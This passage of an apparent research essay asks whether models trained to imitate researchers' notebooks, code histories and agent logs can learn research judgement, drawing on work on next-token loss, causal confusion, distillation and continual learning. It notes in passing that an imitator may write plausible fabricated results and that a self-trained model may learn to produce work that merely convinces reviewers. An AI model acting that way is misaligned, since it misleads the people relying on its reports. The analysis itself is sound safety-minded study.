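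Collins suggests that papers report how hard the result was to get. His sample statement describes 17 months and about 165 runs before the first success, then about seven runs for each new sample. Readers would learn some of Checkhov's patience from a sentence or two like this. Scientists rarely write such sentences, because by convention they look like an admission of weakness.

### What papers leave out

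Machine learning papers have similar gaps. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, examined 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements, and only 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing hyperparameters, the settings a researcher picks before training a model, made up about a quarter of the gaps. These figures are mostly about how to carry out the work, since a reader could know every setting and still not know why the researchers chose it.

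Liu and colleagues also describe a "storytelling tax", the information lost when authors present a branching search as a straight line. Failed experiments and rejected hypotheses disappear, along with the order in which things happened. Collins's laser builders show how much the order can change. One group replaced rows of pins with fins, which worked poorly, so they added trigger wires to disturb the electric field. The laser improved, but not for the reasons that had led them to add the wires. One builder said he had four contradictory theories of how such lasers worked. A paper that began with an accepted theory and derived the design from it would be easier to follow, but an imitator would learn from it to expect the theory first.

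The missing record of abandoned directions is more serious, because a learner needs failures to compare with successes. Suppose 1,000 teams each try an approach to some problem, 100 succeed and publish, and 80 of the published approaches reuse an existing dataset.

| | Reused a dataset, and succeeded | Did not reuse one, and succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| If 720 of the 900 abandoned approaches reused a dataset | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
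| If 180 of the 900 abandoned approaches reused a dataset | 80 of 260 (31%) | 20 of 740 (3%) |

Reusing a dataset makes no difference to success in one case and makes it about ten times as likely in the other. The 100 published papers are the same in both cases, so an imitator trained on them would propose reusing a dataset 80% of the time in each. It could not learn from those papers whether reusing a dataset was good judgement or just a common habit.

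Selective reporting also hides what readers need to decide which results to trust. *XScientist* (2026), which proposes a record-keeping system for AI research agents, points out that someone who sees only the final successful experiment can't know whether the result was robust. The researchers may have changed their measure of success halfway through or quietly dropped a baseline that failed. If the researcher with the lie-detecting probes had published her 62% probe without mentioning the other thirty-nine, her readers couldn't have known that the result was probably luck.

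### How children and students learn

Wei Dai replied to Yudkowsky that children, too, have to learn to think human thoughts by imitating other people's words and visible behaviour, without observing the thinking underneath. He grants that this may work only because genes supply key ingredients. But he thinks it's also possible that children run a general imitation-learning algorithm, in which case advanced artificial learners needn't be worse at it. He considers it very risky to rely on this, and gives around a 20% chance that it works and imitators speed up safety research.

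The example shows that a learner can learn how others think from only their words and behaviour, even though the thinking itself is hidden. How far this applies to language models is less clear, because children get much more than a text archive. They watch people act, try things themselves and are told at once when they say something wrong. They also learn the ordinary thinking that nearly all adults share, whereas good research taste is rare.

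Doctoral students are a closer comparison. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, say that new scientists acquire tacit knowledge by working with supervisors and experienced peers, and that no textbook contains it. They cite Polanyi for this and don't test it, but it fits what Collins saw in Glasgow. The knowledge may still be recordable, because much of supervision is talk about particular drafts, graphs and plans, though hardly anyone records that talk.

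### Reviews, debates, advice and post-mortems

Published text does include some of this talk. A good review may say which result the reviewer doubts and which experiment would settle it, although the reviewer sees the work only after the authors have made their choices. Thais and colleagues suggest that review comments might help train models to reason scientifically. Training on publication decisions raises further problems, because those decisions depend on more than the quality of the work.

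Debates are the best public source on how researchers choose problems. *AGI Ruin* contains dozens of verdicts on approaches to alignment, mostly with reasons, and its critics answered at length. But Yudkowsky says that nobody becomes a core alignment researcher by reading the document and agreeing with it, and that the role requires the ability to write it from scratch without prompting. A model could therefore learn all of his verdicts and still be unable to judge a proposal he never discussed.

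Advice has the same problem as Polanyi's cycling formula. "Abandon unpromising projects early" may be true, but it helps only someone who can already recognise an unpromising project. Polanyi also describes a learner driver who memorises the manual and then practises until the instructions become habit. On that view, advice can speed up practice but not replace it. Post-mortems, in which researchers explain why a project failed, are more specific and supply some of the missing failures. But the researchers already know the outcome, and warning signs that seem obvious afterwards may have looked like ordinary noise at the time.

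### What traces add

Traces avoid much of this hindsight. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) introduces ResearchTrails, a dataset of decisions extracted from the code histories of AI research projects on GitHub. Code histories preserve successive versions of a program, including ideas and experiments that the final paper left out. The researchers distilled general research skills from these histories, gave them to frontier models, and had the models generate the next decision in projects not used in the distillation. The models did better with these skills than with skills distilled from the final papers alone.

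This is direct evidence that code histories hold information about next steps that papers lack. However, the test measures agreement with recorded decisions, some of which were presumably mistakes. The dataset also covers only AI conference projects that kept such histories.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that records of past experiments can also improve a model's predictions of new ones and guide later research, sometimes even when the new experiments take place in a different setting. It recommends keeping records of experiments that brought no improvement. The models read the records as they worked rather than learning them in training, and the evidence that records help across settings comes only from experiments in language-model pretraining. The paper cautions that better predictions don't guarantee more effective research.

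Liu and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that when researchers work through conversations with AI agents, every instruction, design choice and abandoned direction already exists as text. Each time a researcher accepts, rejects or revises something, they argue, the log gains a judgement of what good research is. Their software collects these events in the background and labels each suggestion as the person's or the AI's. Without these labels, a model trained on the logs to imitate researchers would partly be imitating another model.

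Even so, "every" is too strong. A researcher who thinks for an hour and then types "drop this and try the smaller model" has recorded her decision but none of the thinking behind it. Logs also omit conversations with colleagues and projects she considered but never started.

Detailed records of failure can also mislead. On five open-ended research tasks, Liu and colleagues found that records of failed runs helped agents progress faster, but could also keep a capable agent from looking beyond what earlier runs had tried. A failed run shows that one version of an idea didn't work under certain conditions. Deciding whether to abandon the idea takes judgement that the record may not contain.

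Yudkowsky is therefore right that words show only part of a researcher's thinking, but his claim that no dataset can hold the rest is too strong. Much of what papers omit could be written down, especially in research done on computers, and a record of choices can narrow a learner's guesses about unstated reasons. Current datasets still miss a lot and cover the four choices of taste unevenly.

| Record | Problem | Approach | Next step | Which results to trust |
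|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished papers | The chosen problem, without its rivals | The one that worked | Few, often out of order | Results the authors kept |
| Reviews and debates | Arguments about what matters | Objections to a finished choice | Requests for further experiments | Explicit doubts about particular results |
| Advice and post-mortems | General rules and regrets | Some failures, with hindsight | Little | Warning signs, with hindsight |
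| Notebooks and code histories | Very little, as most begin later | Abandoned attempts, often without reasons | Many, in order | What the researcher reran or dropped |
| Conversations with AI agents | Only if they begin before the project does | Alternatives and some reasons | Most of what the researcher delegated | Doubts that the researcher typed |

The written record covers next steps best and the choice of problem worst. Researchers often choose a problem in conversation, rarely write down the ones they reject, and create a project folder only after choosing. A model trained on the probe researcher's files could learn to check a high score before trusting it, but the files would contain almost nothing about why she chose to work on lie detection.

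## Whether learning to predict the record teaches that judgement

Even if a developer collects notebooks, code histories and chat logs that contain clues to researchers' judgement, a model trained on these records can often predict what a researcher wrote next without having learned why she wrote it.

### What a perfect predictor would have to know

Yudkowsky thinks no dataset can hold human thought, but he has also given the best argument that prediction could recover it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting what somebody writes is harder than writing it. Someone asked to make up words can say whatever comes to mind, but a system that gave even 20% probability to her next word would need a detailed model of her mind. A researcher can make a mistake without trying, but a system that predicts which mistake she will make has to model how she thinks. Yudkowsky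 credits the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever with a short version of the idea, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

In the example of the lie-detecting probes, one researcher might follow a line such as "Layer 12 scores 62%" with "promising, collect more data", and another with "best of forty, probably luck". A perfect predictor would give each continuation the right probability in every notebook, so it would have to take account of how many probes the writer had trained, how many test cases she had used and how careful she had been so far. A developer could then give it the notebook of an unusually careful researcher and use the probabilities to identify her likely choice, which would count as taste for the purposes of the proposal.

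Nobody has a perfect predictor. The average loss of a real model is

loss = H + gap

where H is the loss of the perfect predictor, which is above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable, and the gap is never negative. Yudkowsky's argument describes a model whose gap is zero. If the gap is positive, the argument doesn't tell us where the model falls short, and it could fall short at exactly the points where judgement matters.

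One commenter who defends the post accepts that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to what a particular system will achieve. The commenter reads the post as claiming only that training still rewards improvement after a model reaches human ability. That seems right, but the reward for learning judgement may be very small.

### Five choices in ten thousand tokens

Consider a research record of 10,000 tokens that contains five pivotal choices, each expressed in a single token. One model gives the right choice a probability of 0.1 each time, and a second model gives it 0.9. On everything else they are equally good. The second model's total loss is lower by

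5 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = 5 × ln 9 ≈ 11 nats

Averaged over the whole record, the two models' losses differ by 0.0011 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). Yet if both models carried out the project themselves, the first would get all five choices right once in 100,000 attempts, and the second 59% of the time.

A third model could match that reduction in loss without making any better choices. Raising the probability of each of 93 stock words from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce the total loss by the same 11 nats, and a record of this length has thousands of stock words. A developer who looked only at average loss couldn't tell the second model from the third.

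Training can make both of these gains, and it makes larger updates for badly predicted tokens. The update to the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A research choice with a probability of 0.1 therefore gets an update proportional to 0.9, compared with 0.2 for a stock word at 0.8. But stock words are far more common and look the same in every paper, so their updates add up. Good choices look different in each project, so learning from them helps in new projects only if the model finds what they have in common.

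There is some evidence that average loss can hide differences that matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes work by Fang and colleagues, who classed about 9% of tokens in natural text as key. Models' perplexity on those tokens correlated almost perfectly with their performance on tasks (about −0.96), while perplexity on the other tokens had almost no relation to it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), the work concerned long documents, and the key tokens are ones that depend on the wider context. On short texts, ordinary perplexity predicts performance well. Research records are long, so the finding is relevant, but the tasks tested whether models could use a long text, not whether they could choose a good experiment.

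### Learning everything except the choice

In some tasks, models never learn the pivotal choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) give a simple example in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They used a star-shaped graph, with several separate paths leading out from a central point, and trained models to write out the path from the centre to a given goal. The task is easy if you start at the goal and trace the path backwards, because there is only one way to go.

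Suppose there are ten paths of five steps each. Only the first step is hard, since every later point follows from the one before it. During training, the model predicts each step given the correct earlier steps, so it can get steps two to five right by looking up which point comes next, without using the goal. That leaves only the first step from which to learn the whole backward search. If the model fails to learn this, it has to guess among the ten paths at the first step. It still predicts the other four steps perfectly, but when it has to write the path alone, it reaches the goal one time in ten.

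Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure in two types of neural network, even on new graphs of the same kind as the training graphs. They call the lookup a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. More data doesn't help, according to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025).

Once a research log contains "train a probe on each layer", much of the next month's work is predictable, including the code, the tables and the choice of plots. A model can predict all of this well without learning why the researcher chose to train probes instead of pursuing other questions.

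The star graph is an extreme case, however, and the 2025 paper calls it a "textbook adversarial example". *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) changed the task so that the earlier steps no longer revealed the later ones, and models with ordinary next-token training began to learn to plan. Training them to predict several tokens ahead worked better still. Research logs probably fall between these cases, because the reasons for a choice often affect later entries. For example, a researcher who chose probes because they are cheap will mention the budget again.

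Larger models and more data might still teach judgement, because gains from learning style run out. Once a model gives a stock word a probability of 0.99, its loss on that word can fall by at most another 0.01 nats, so more of the remaining improvement has to come from harder tokens. But many hard tokens are hard because they are arbitrary, such as the name of a file, and training also pushes the model to predict those.

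A developer can remove the effect of style by computing the loss on the choices alone, which is the idea behind fine-tuning models on recorded decisions. In the example, the average loss per choice then falls from 2.30 to 0.11 when the model learns to choose well, and better phrasing doesn't lower it. But each record then provides five training signals instead of 10,000.

### Things the imitator cannot see

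Computing the loss on choices doesn't help if the model never receives the reason for a choice. Rohatgi and colleagues' guarantee also excludes this case.

Suppose a researcher looks at a plot after each training run. She restarts the run if the plot shows a sudden spike, as it does in 30% of runs, and otherwise continues. She logs only "run finished", followed by "restart" or "continue". From the log alone, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 30% for "restart" and 70% for "continue". If a developer lets a model that predicts this perfectly run experiments, it restarts 30% of the runs at random. However many such logs it trains on, its choice matches hers only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), and it continues 70% of the runs that spiked.

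The problem is worse if the researcher writes down her reason. Her log might say "restart, loss spiked at step 4,000", and the imitator learns to write such sentences 30% of the time without having seen any plot. Everyone who wrote that sentence in the training data had looked at the plot, so the imitator's later entries will treat the spike as real. The results sections of papers pose the same problem on a larger scale, and Yudkowsky uses them as an example of text that may be too hard for any human to predict. A model that can't predict the results and hasn't run the experiment learns to write plausible results.

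The developer can often fix this easily by recording the plot along with the log and giving the imitator the same kind of plots while it works. This is harder when the researcher relied on an unrecorded conversation or on ten years of failed projects.

### The brake light

An imitator can also fail when it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks trained to imitate a human driver from images. One network's images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other network gets the same images with the dashboard covered.

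In the recordings, the light is on in almost every image in which the driver is braking, so the light predicts braking very well. The network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It scores well on the recordings, including new ones, because there the human does the braking and the light comes on. When the network drives the car itself and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the network doesn't brake. The other network has to rely on what it sees of the road, so it learns to brake for pedestrians.

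The car is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues cite similar results from an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. Of two imitators, only one was given information about where the car had recently been. It predicted the human's driving better on recordings it hadn't trained on, scoring 0.834 against the other's 0.989 (lower is better). But when the two drove, it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues also found that giving an imitator its previous move in the video game Pong improved its predictions but made it play worse. In both games the imitator with the lower loss made worse choices, which matters for the hypothesis that a lower loss brings better choices.

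A researcher who distrusts a result might create a folder called "checks" and spend the afternoon running control experiments. Her logs almost always show the folder when she runs controls, so an imitator can learn to run them when the folder exists. To learn what made her suspicious, it would have to learn to predict when she creates the folder, which is one line among hundreds in the logs. If it doesn't learn this, it will rarely create the folder when it works alone, so it will rarely run the controls.

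*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common version of this failure, in which the imitator repeats the previous action. Researchers also repeat themselves. If a researcher changes direction at one step in twenty, an imitator that always proposes continuing will agree with her 95% of the time, but it will be wrong every time she judges that she should stop.

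To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work from any subset of its inputs, so that each subset is a guess about what causes the expert's actions. To find the best guess, they either ask the expert what to do in situations where the guesses disagree most, or let the network act on each guess and measure the reward it earns. The first method needs an expert who can answer and the second needs outcomes, so neither works from recordings alone.

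These experiments used small networks and narrow tasks. A language model learns from many thousands of researchers, and some of them run controls without creating a folder, which weakens the false clue. Developers can also check for the problem by deleting the folder from a log and seeing whether the model still suggests controls. But variety among researchers won't remove a clue that nearly all their records share, such as the tendency to describe controls only in papers whose results passed them.

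### What copying a stronger model taught

Developers have also trained models to imitate other AI systems. This is a cleaner test because they can compare the copy with the original on any number of questions. In 2023, many people hoped that small open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written each answer rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

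Other measurements gave different results. The table shows how the models changed after being trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers on a broad range of topics. For the two measures of style, the ChatGPT column compares a second answer from ChatGPT with its first.

| | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 98% | 98% |
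| Score on factual questions (13-billion-parameter model) | 20 | 15 | 31 |

The imitators had learned almost everything about how ChatGPT's answers looked, but they had become worse at getting facts right. When asked a technical question about machine learning, ChatGPT and an imitator both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitator's answer was completely wrong. The pessimists expect an imitator of alignment researchers to produce the same kind of answer.

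Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation could teach more than style. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions, its score rose to 27. Starting from a stronger base model helped much more than adding broad imitation data. They argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from its own training than another model could learn from a small set of its answers. They also warn that a model trained to give answers beyond its knowledge learns to guess, just as the imitator of the training log learned to report spikes.

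The study is three years old, and its models were weak by current standards. They also copied finished answers, which resemble papers more than traces. Later work on distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's outputs, often uses the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Including the reasoning can make a large difference. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a case in which training on a stronger model's answers alone lowered a student's accuracy from 71.2% to 61.0%.

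Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained two student models to predict the product of a chemical reaction. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, explained 40,000 reactions with access to the correct products, and the students learned to write the explanation followed by the product. A student with 8 billion parameters improved from 1.2% to 31.0%. A newer student with 27 billion parameters, trained on the same explanations, improved from 26.3% to 79.0%, above the 57.4% that Kimi K3 scored without seeing the answers.

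This is strong evidence that imitating reasoning can pass on ability as well as style, and that how much a student can learn depends on its starting point. It's weaker evidence that a student can surpass its teacher by imitation alone, because the training data included the correct products. The dataset also often leaves out the chemical that drives a reaction, so the students partly learned how the dataset records such cases.

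The smaller student learned a particular style of reasoning along with the chemistry. Before training, all of its answers included phrases such as "wait", where it reconsidered. After training, only 13% did, close to the 11% of Kimi K3's explanations that contained such phrases. One possible reason for Kimi K3's low rate is that the product was already known, so there was nothing to reconsider. Researchers writing up a finished project are in the same position. When Aneesh and colleagues asked the trained student to consider alternatives, it used these phrases more than twice as often but was no more accurate. Both before and after the later stages of its training, it also gave up 22–32% of its correct answers when simply told they were wrong.

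Other studies disagree about what a student model learns from its teacher. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that after distillation, a student attended more to the key sentences in a solution that its teacher attended to, which suggests that more than wording transfers. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a coding agent with the Claude model it had learned from. The agent used all the same kinds of action as its teacher, but its successful runs resembled the teacher's only slightly more than its failed runs did (0.204 against 0.193 on a measure of shared action patterns), so copying the teacher's procedure evidently didn't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed.

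All these tasks have answers that someone can check, so developers can see which explanations to keep and whether the student has improved. They can't check the choice of a research problem in this way. The crowd workers' ratings are probably the result that best indicates what would happen if developers judged an imitator's research proposals by reading them.

### Whether an imitator has to be average

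An imitator could choose better than the researchers it copies, because a group's combined judgement can be better than that of any of its members. If half of the researchers in its data choose well and half choose badly, combining their judgement could let it choose well more than half the time.

Suppose three judges each pick the better of two experiments 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right about 92% of the time.

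A language model can take a similar vote through its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. At temperature τ, the model picks option y with a probability proportional to

p(y)^(1/τ)

where p(y) is the probability it learned from its data. If 60% of researchers in some situation choose option A and 40% choose B, the model picks A 60% of the time at τ = 1, 69% at τ = 0.5, and practically always as τ approaches zero. In effect, it goes with the majority.

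In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess by training models to predict moves from online games, using only players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. They also proved that, in their idealised setting, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't do better than its best demonstrator, because its results are an average of theirs. The improvement therefore comes entirely from the majority vote that low-temperature sampling produces.

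Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and they blunder in different ways, so the vote removes the blunders. This is encouraging for research, where a few choices can also decide a project. A model that imitates many decent researchers might avoid the occasional errors that each of them makes.

The demonstrators don't need to be equally good at everything. If four specialists are each always right in their own area and guess among five options elsewhere, each is right 40% of the time across the four areas. On any question, the relevant specialist puts all their weight on the right option and the other three spread theirs evenly, so the right option gets 40% of the total and each wrong one gets 15%. A low-temperature imitator, which picks the option with the most weight, would be right every time. Abreu, Zhang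 and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish this skill selection from the removal of random errors, and add a third route, skill generalisation. They found that diverse training data helps models surpass their sources, although the experts in their study were simulated.

All this depends on people making different errors. If the three judges take their view from the same influential paper in half of all cases, and that view is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 74.2% of the time. If they always take their view from that paper, the majority is right 70% of the time, no matter how many judges there are. The effect is worse with the four specialists, because if the three non-specialists share one misconception instead of guessing, the wrong option gets 75% of the weight and the imitator is wrong every time.

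Lowering the temperature makes a popular error more common. If 60% of researchers favour an approach that won't work and the rest favour one that will, an imitator at τ = 1 chooses correctly 40% of the time, and an imitator at τ near zero almost never does. In the chess experiment, the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' moves varied less, so there was less random error to remove. Aneesh and colleagues saw a similar limit when they took a vote among nine answers from their smaller student. Voting improved accuracy overall, but not on one class of reactions where the student almost never produced the right answer.

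Researchers in a field read the same papers, learn from the same few supervisors and apply to the same funders, so they probably share many of their errors about which problems matter. Their mistakes in running an experiment are more likely to differ, so pooling their judgements should help more with choosing the next step in an experiment than with choosing the problem. Before 1999, a majority vote among the laboratories measuring sapphire would have gone against the Moscow group, the only one that knew how to get a high value. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is about removing errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

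## Whether a fixed copy can replace a researcher who keeps learning

Suppose a model learns by imitation to make research choices as well as the people in its training data. When its training ends, it has the taste those people had when their records stopped. Those people keep working, and in five years some of them will make much better choices than they do now.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies how brains learn, doubts that the model could improve in the same way. In March 2026 he argued that no practical system can "imitation-learn how to continual-learn". Continual learning here means that a system's understanding changes lastingly as it works, beyond the text it can see at one time (its context).

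### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts from the premise that people change in lasting ways as they work. He compares the brain to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began with random moves and became an expert by playing against itself. Both have a way of choosing the next action and a rule that permanently adjusts their internal connections to improve later actions. Such learning can build on itself for years and produce skills that nobody demonstrated. Byrnes thinks no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what she would gain by spending twenty years becoming a world expert.

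After training, an imitator's weights (its parameters) normally stay fixed. It computes temporary numbers, called activations, from the text in its context. These activations have to represent whatever a person would learn through changes in her brain.

Byrnes illustrates this with a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a developer records the network as it improves from random play over a million steps, trains an imitator to predict its moves, and then freezes the imitator's weights. The original would keep improving if it kept running. Byrnes doesn't believe the imitator would, even with every earlier move in its context.

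Byrnes gives a practical reason. With unlimited computing power, an imitator could search through all possible programs, find the one that produced the recording, and run it. Real training finds only the closest match among the things one particular network can compute. Byrnes thinks this match is very unlikely to contain a second learning system that goes through millions of updates of its own. He argues that, in practice, a developer can find out where a learning process leads only by running it, which is no longer imitation learning.

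On this view, an imitator can copy a researcher as she is today, or as she would be after a month of studying an introductory subject. But it can't copy the learning itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to years of building a subject that nobody has written about. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few weight updates using its context alone. He thinks future models might match what a large group of human geniuses could do in a minute, but not what they could do in a hundred years.

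One commenter objected that the problem is the transformer, the network design behind current language models, rather than imitation. Byrnes largely agrees, and thinks training with rewards wouldn't teach a fixed network to keep learning either. So on this question we can use results from models trained with both imitation and rewards, without first working out which part of the training produced them.

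Some researchers have trained networks on recordings of other programs learning, and report that the networks learn how to learn. Byrnes objects that such a network may only be repeating strategies its teacher discovered in the recordings. He suggests ending the recordings well before the teacher stops improving, then checking whether the imitator improves beyond that point. One commenter cited a graph as evidence that it does, then conceded having misread it. Another wrote a small program that imitated a standard rule for choosing among slot machines. The program trained on 50-step games and reportedly kept learning until step 100. But that rule needs only each machine's average payout and the number of plays, which is far less than a researcher learns over a career.

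### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes also imagines a language model trained on data without linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) or anything that builds on it. The developer then puts linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and asks it to extend the subject. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, and that it would fail just as badly if the context also held the notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject. On his view, even perfect traces of their work wouldn't help.

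The difficulty is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix M, for example, is a non-zero vector v that satisfies

Mv = λv

where λ is a number. This means that M stretches or shrinks v without turning it off its line. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix is, or how it multiplies a vector, can't make sense of the equation or of any sentence that relies on it.

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed series of layers. Each layer can use what earlier layers computed about any of the text so far, but not the results of later layers. If a model has to understand matrix multiplication before it can understand eigenvectors, the layers that process eigenvectors must come after those that process multiplication.

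Suppose a model has 80 layers and needs ten of them to understand each new concept. In one pass, it can then understand a chain of at most eight new concepts, each building on the last, no matter how many textbooks are in its context. If it had learned the same concepts in training, its early layers could recognise them and leave the later layers free for new work.

Studying matrices for a few weeks changes a student's brain before she reads the chapter on eigenvectors. Byrnes adds that if the student could send her notes back in time to before the course, they wouldn't help her much, because she would still have to spend weeks learning the concepts.

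Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment. As indirect evidence for his prediction, he points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data and that models tend to fail in unusual private codebases whose complexities appear nowhere on the internet. Both facts fit his account, but we would also expect them if models could learn new concepts from context only slowly and unreliably.

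### Notes, rewards and retraining

The most detailed reply to Byrnes is that the limit on layers applies to only one token at a time. Each token a model writes is produced from its last layer's output and becomes input to its first layer in the next pass. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore take up to 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 steps in sequence. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation in terms it already understands, and build on that explanation later.

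Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just like more textbook text. The textbooks in its context already explain what a matrix is, but the model has to make sense of all this text again on each new pass, with the same number of layers. Another commenter added that a single token has to convey everything the model works out in one pass, which is at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

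The commenter who raised the objection accepted that notes would be useless if no text could explain linear algebra to an unprepared model in one pass, but thought such a text might exist for models in the near future. The text may not need to explain everything at once. For example, a model that knows ordinary algebra can follow a note's recipe for finding eigenvectors without thinking about what an eigenvector is. Byrnes would call this following instructions without understanding, and he doubts that anyone could extend a subject that way. The dispute therefore depends on how many new concepts a researcher has to hold in mind together to make progress.

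The same commenter suggested that rewards could train a model to write notes that its own early layers can use. The model could learn to try several explanations, and to look for another when one doesn't help. The commenter admitted that current models are bad at this and that reward training is an inefficient way to teach it. Teaching it this way would also weaken the case for imitation, because notes that suit a network's early layers don't have to resemble what a human researcher would write.

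A simpler reply is that research may not need many new concepts. Models already contain a lot of knowledge about statistics, computer science and machine learning, and the commenter thinks many easy improvements in AI require little more. Byrnes similarly thinks that a person who had read two billion lines of code could, without learning anything new, do programming tasks that take skilled people eight hours. If he is right, models can do such tasks without learning, so their success isn't evidence that they can learn. Whether this helps the proposal depends on how many alignment problems need new concepts.

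Developers could also update the weights periodically. A model might work for several months, keeping what it learns in its context, and developers could then train the next version on its best results. Byrnes agrees that this would be real continual learning but says it wouldn't be imitation, because the improvement would come from the process that generates and selects the new data. He also doubts that a closed system of language models could get useful new concepts into its own weights this way. When somebody cited a recent success in mathematics, he replied that the system relied on software to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such software existed, but he left the question open.

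The distinction matters because the safety argument for imitators depends on their resemblance to people. A model that trains on its own successes will move towards whatever the selection favours. If human reviewers select the successes, the model may learn to produce work that convinces them. If developers instead retrain the model only on new human work, it remains an imitator but learns only what people have already learned.

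In a separate exchange, another commenter proposed using imitation to copy the way people learn as well as what they know. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if developers already had a family of learning algorithms that included the human one. He asked why, in that case, they shouldn't run a million copies of one researcher at a hundred times human speed. The commenter replied that no human has lived for a thousand years, so nobody knows what a faithful copy should do after that long.

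### What recent experiments found

Many researchers define continual learning more broadly than Byrnes does. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts lasting changes to an agent's stored notes and files as well as changes to its weights. Most recent experiments on language models therefore test the substitute that Byrnes rejects, in which the weights stay fixed and the agent saves its experience as text.

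In the experiment closest to his linear algebra example, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models on English text from before 1931 and gave them a modern programming test. They gave the models a few example programs in context and a hundred attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, and every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, the example function encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

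This fits Byrnes's prediction, and performance improved only slowly as the models grew. But the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the models received a handful of examples rather than a textbook.

In a simpler experiment, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026, *Nothing from Something*) trained small models on sums that used the digits one to nine, then tested them on sums with zero. The models failed, even those that had first learned English from text stripped of arithmetic. They improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and the models that had learned English needed about half as many. When the researchers left out a different digit instead, the models could handle sums that used it. So a little training on zero gave the models a concept they hadn't learned from the other digits. However, the researchers didn't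 explain zero to the models in context, and results from models with 124 million parameters can't show what a frontier model would do with an explanation.

Frontier models learn some new material from context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 1,899 expert-written tasks that depend on unfamiliar documents, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a new product. A model without the documents solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, ten models from around the end of 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was only 11.8% on tasks closer to research, such as inferring a law from experimental data.

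These low scores don't necessarily support Byrnes's explanation. The documents averaged about 10,000 tokens, much shorter than a textbook, and Dou and colleagues found that models often failed because they ignored the documents' contents. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined in these tasks to something in the task or its documents, usually an explicit statement. Overlooking an explicit statement is a different problem from running out of layers, and one that better training may fix.

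Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured whether agents get better at a job as they do more of it. In one job, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels and scores more highly if it needs fewer trial queries. They define the gain from experience as

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

where r₁ is the agent's average score with its earlier experience, r₀ is its average score when it starts each question fresh, and r_max is the highest possible score. If an agent scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%.

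Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest gain of any system, 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback exposed them. A researcher who did this would have trouble deciding which results to trust, which is the fourth choice of taste.

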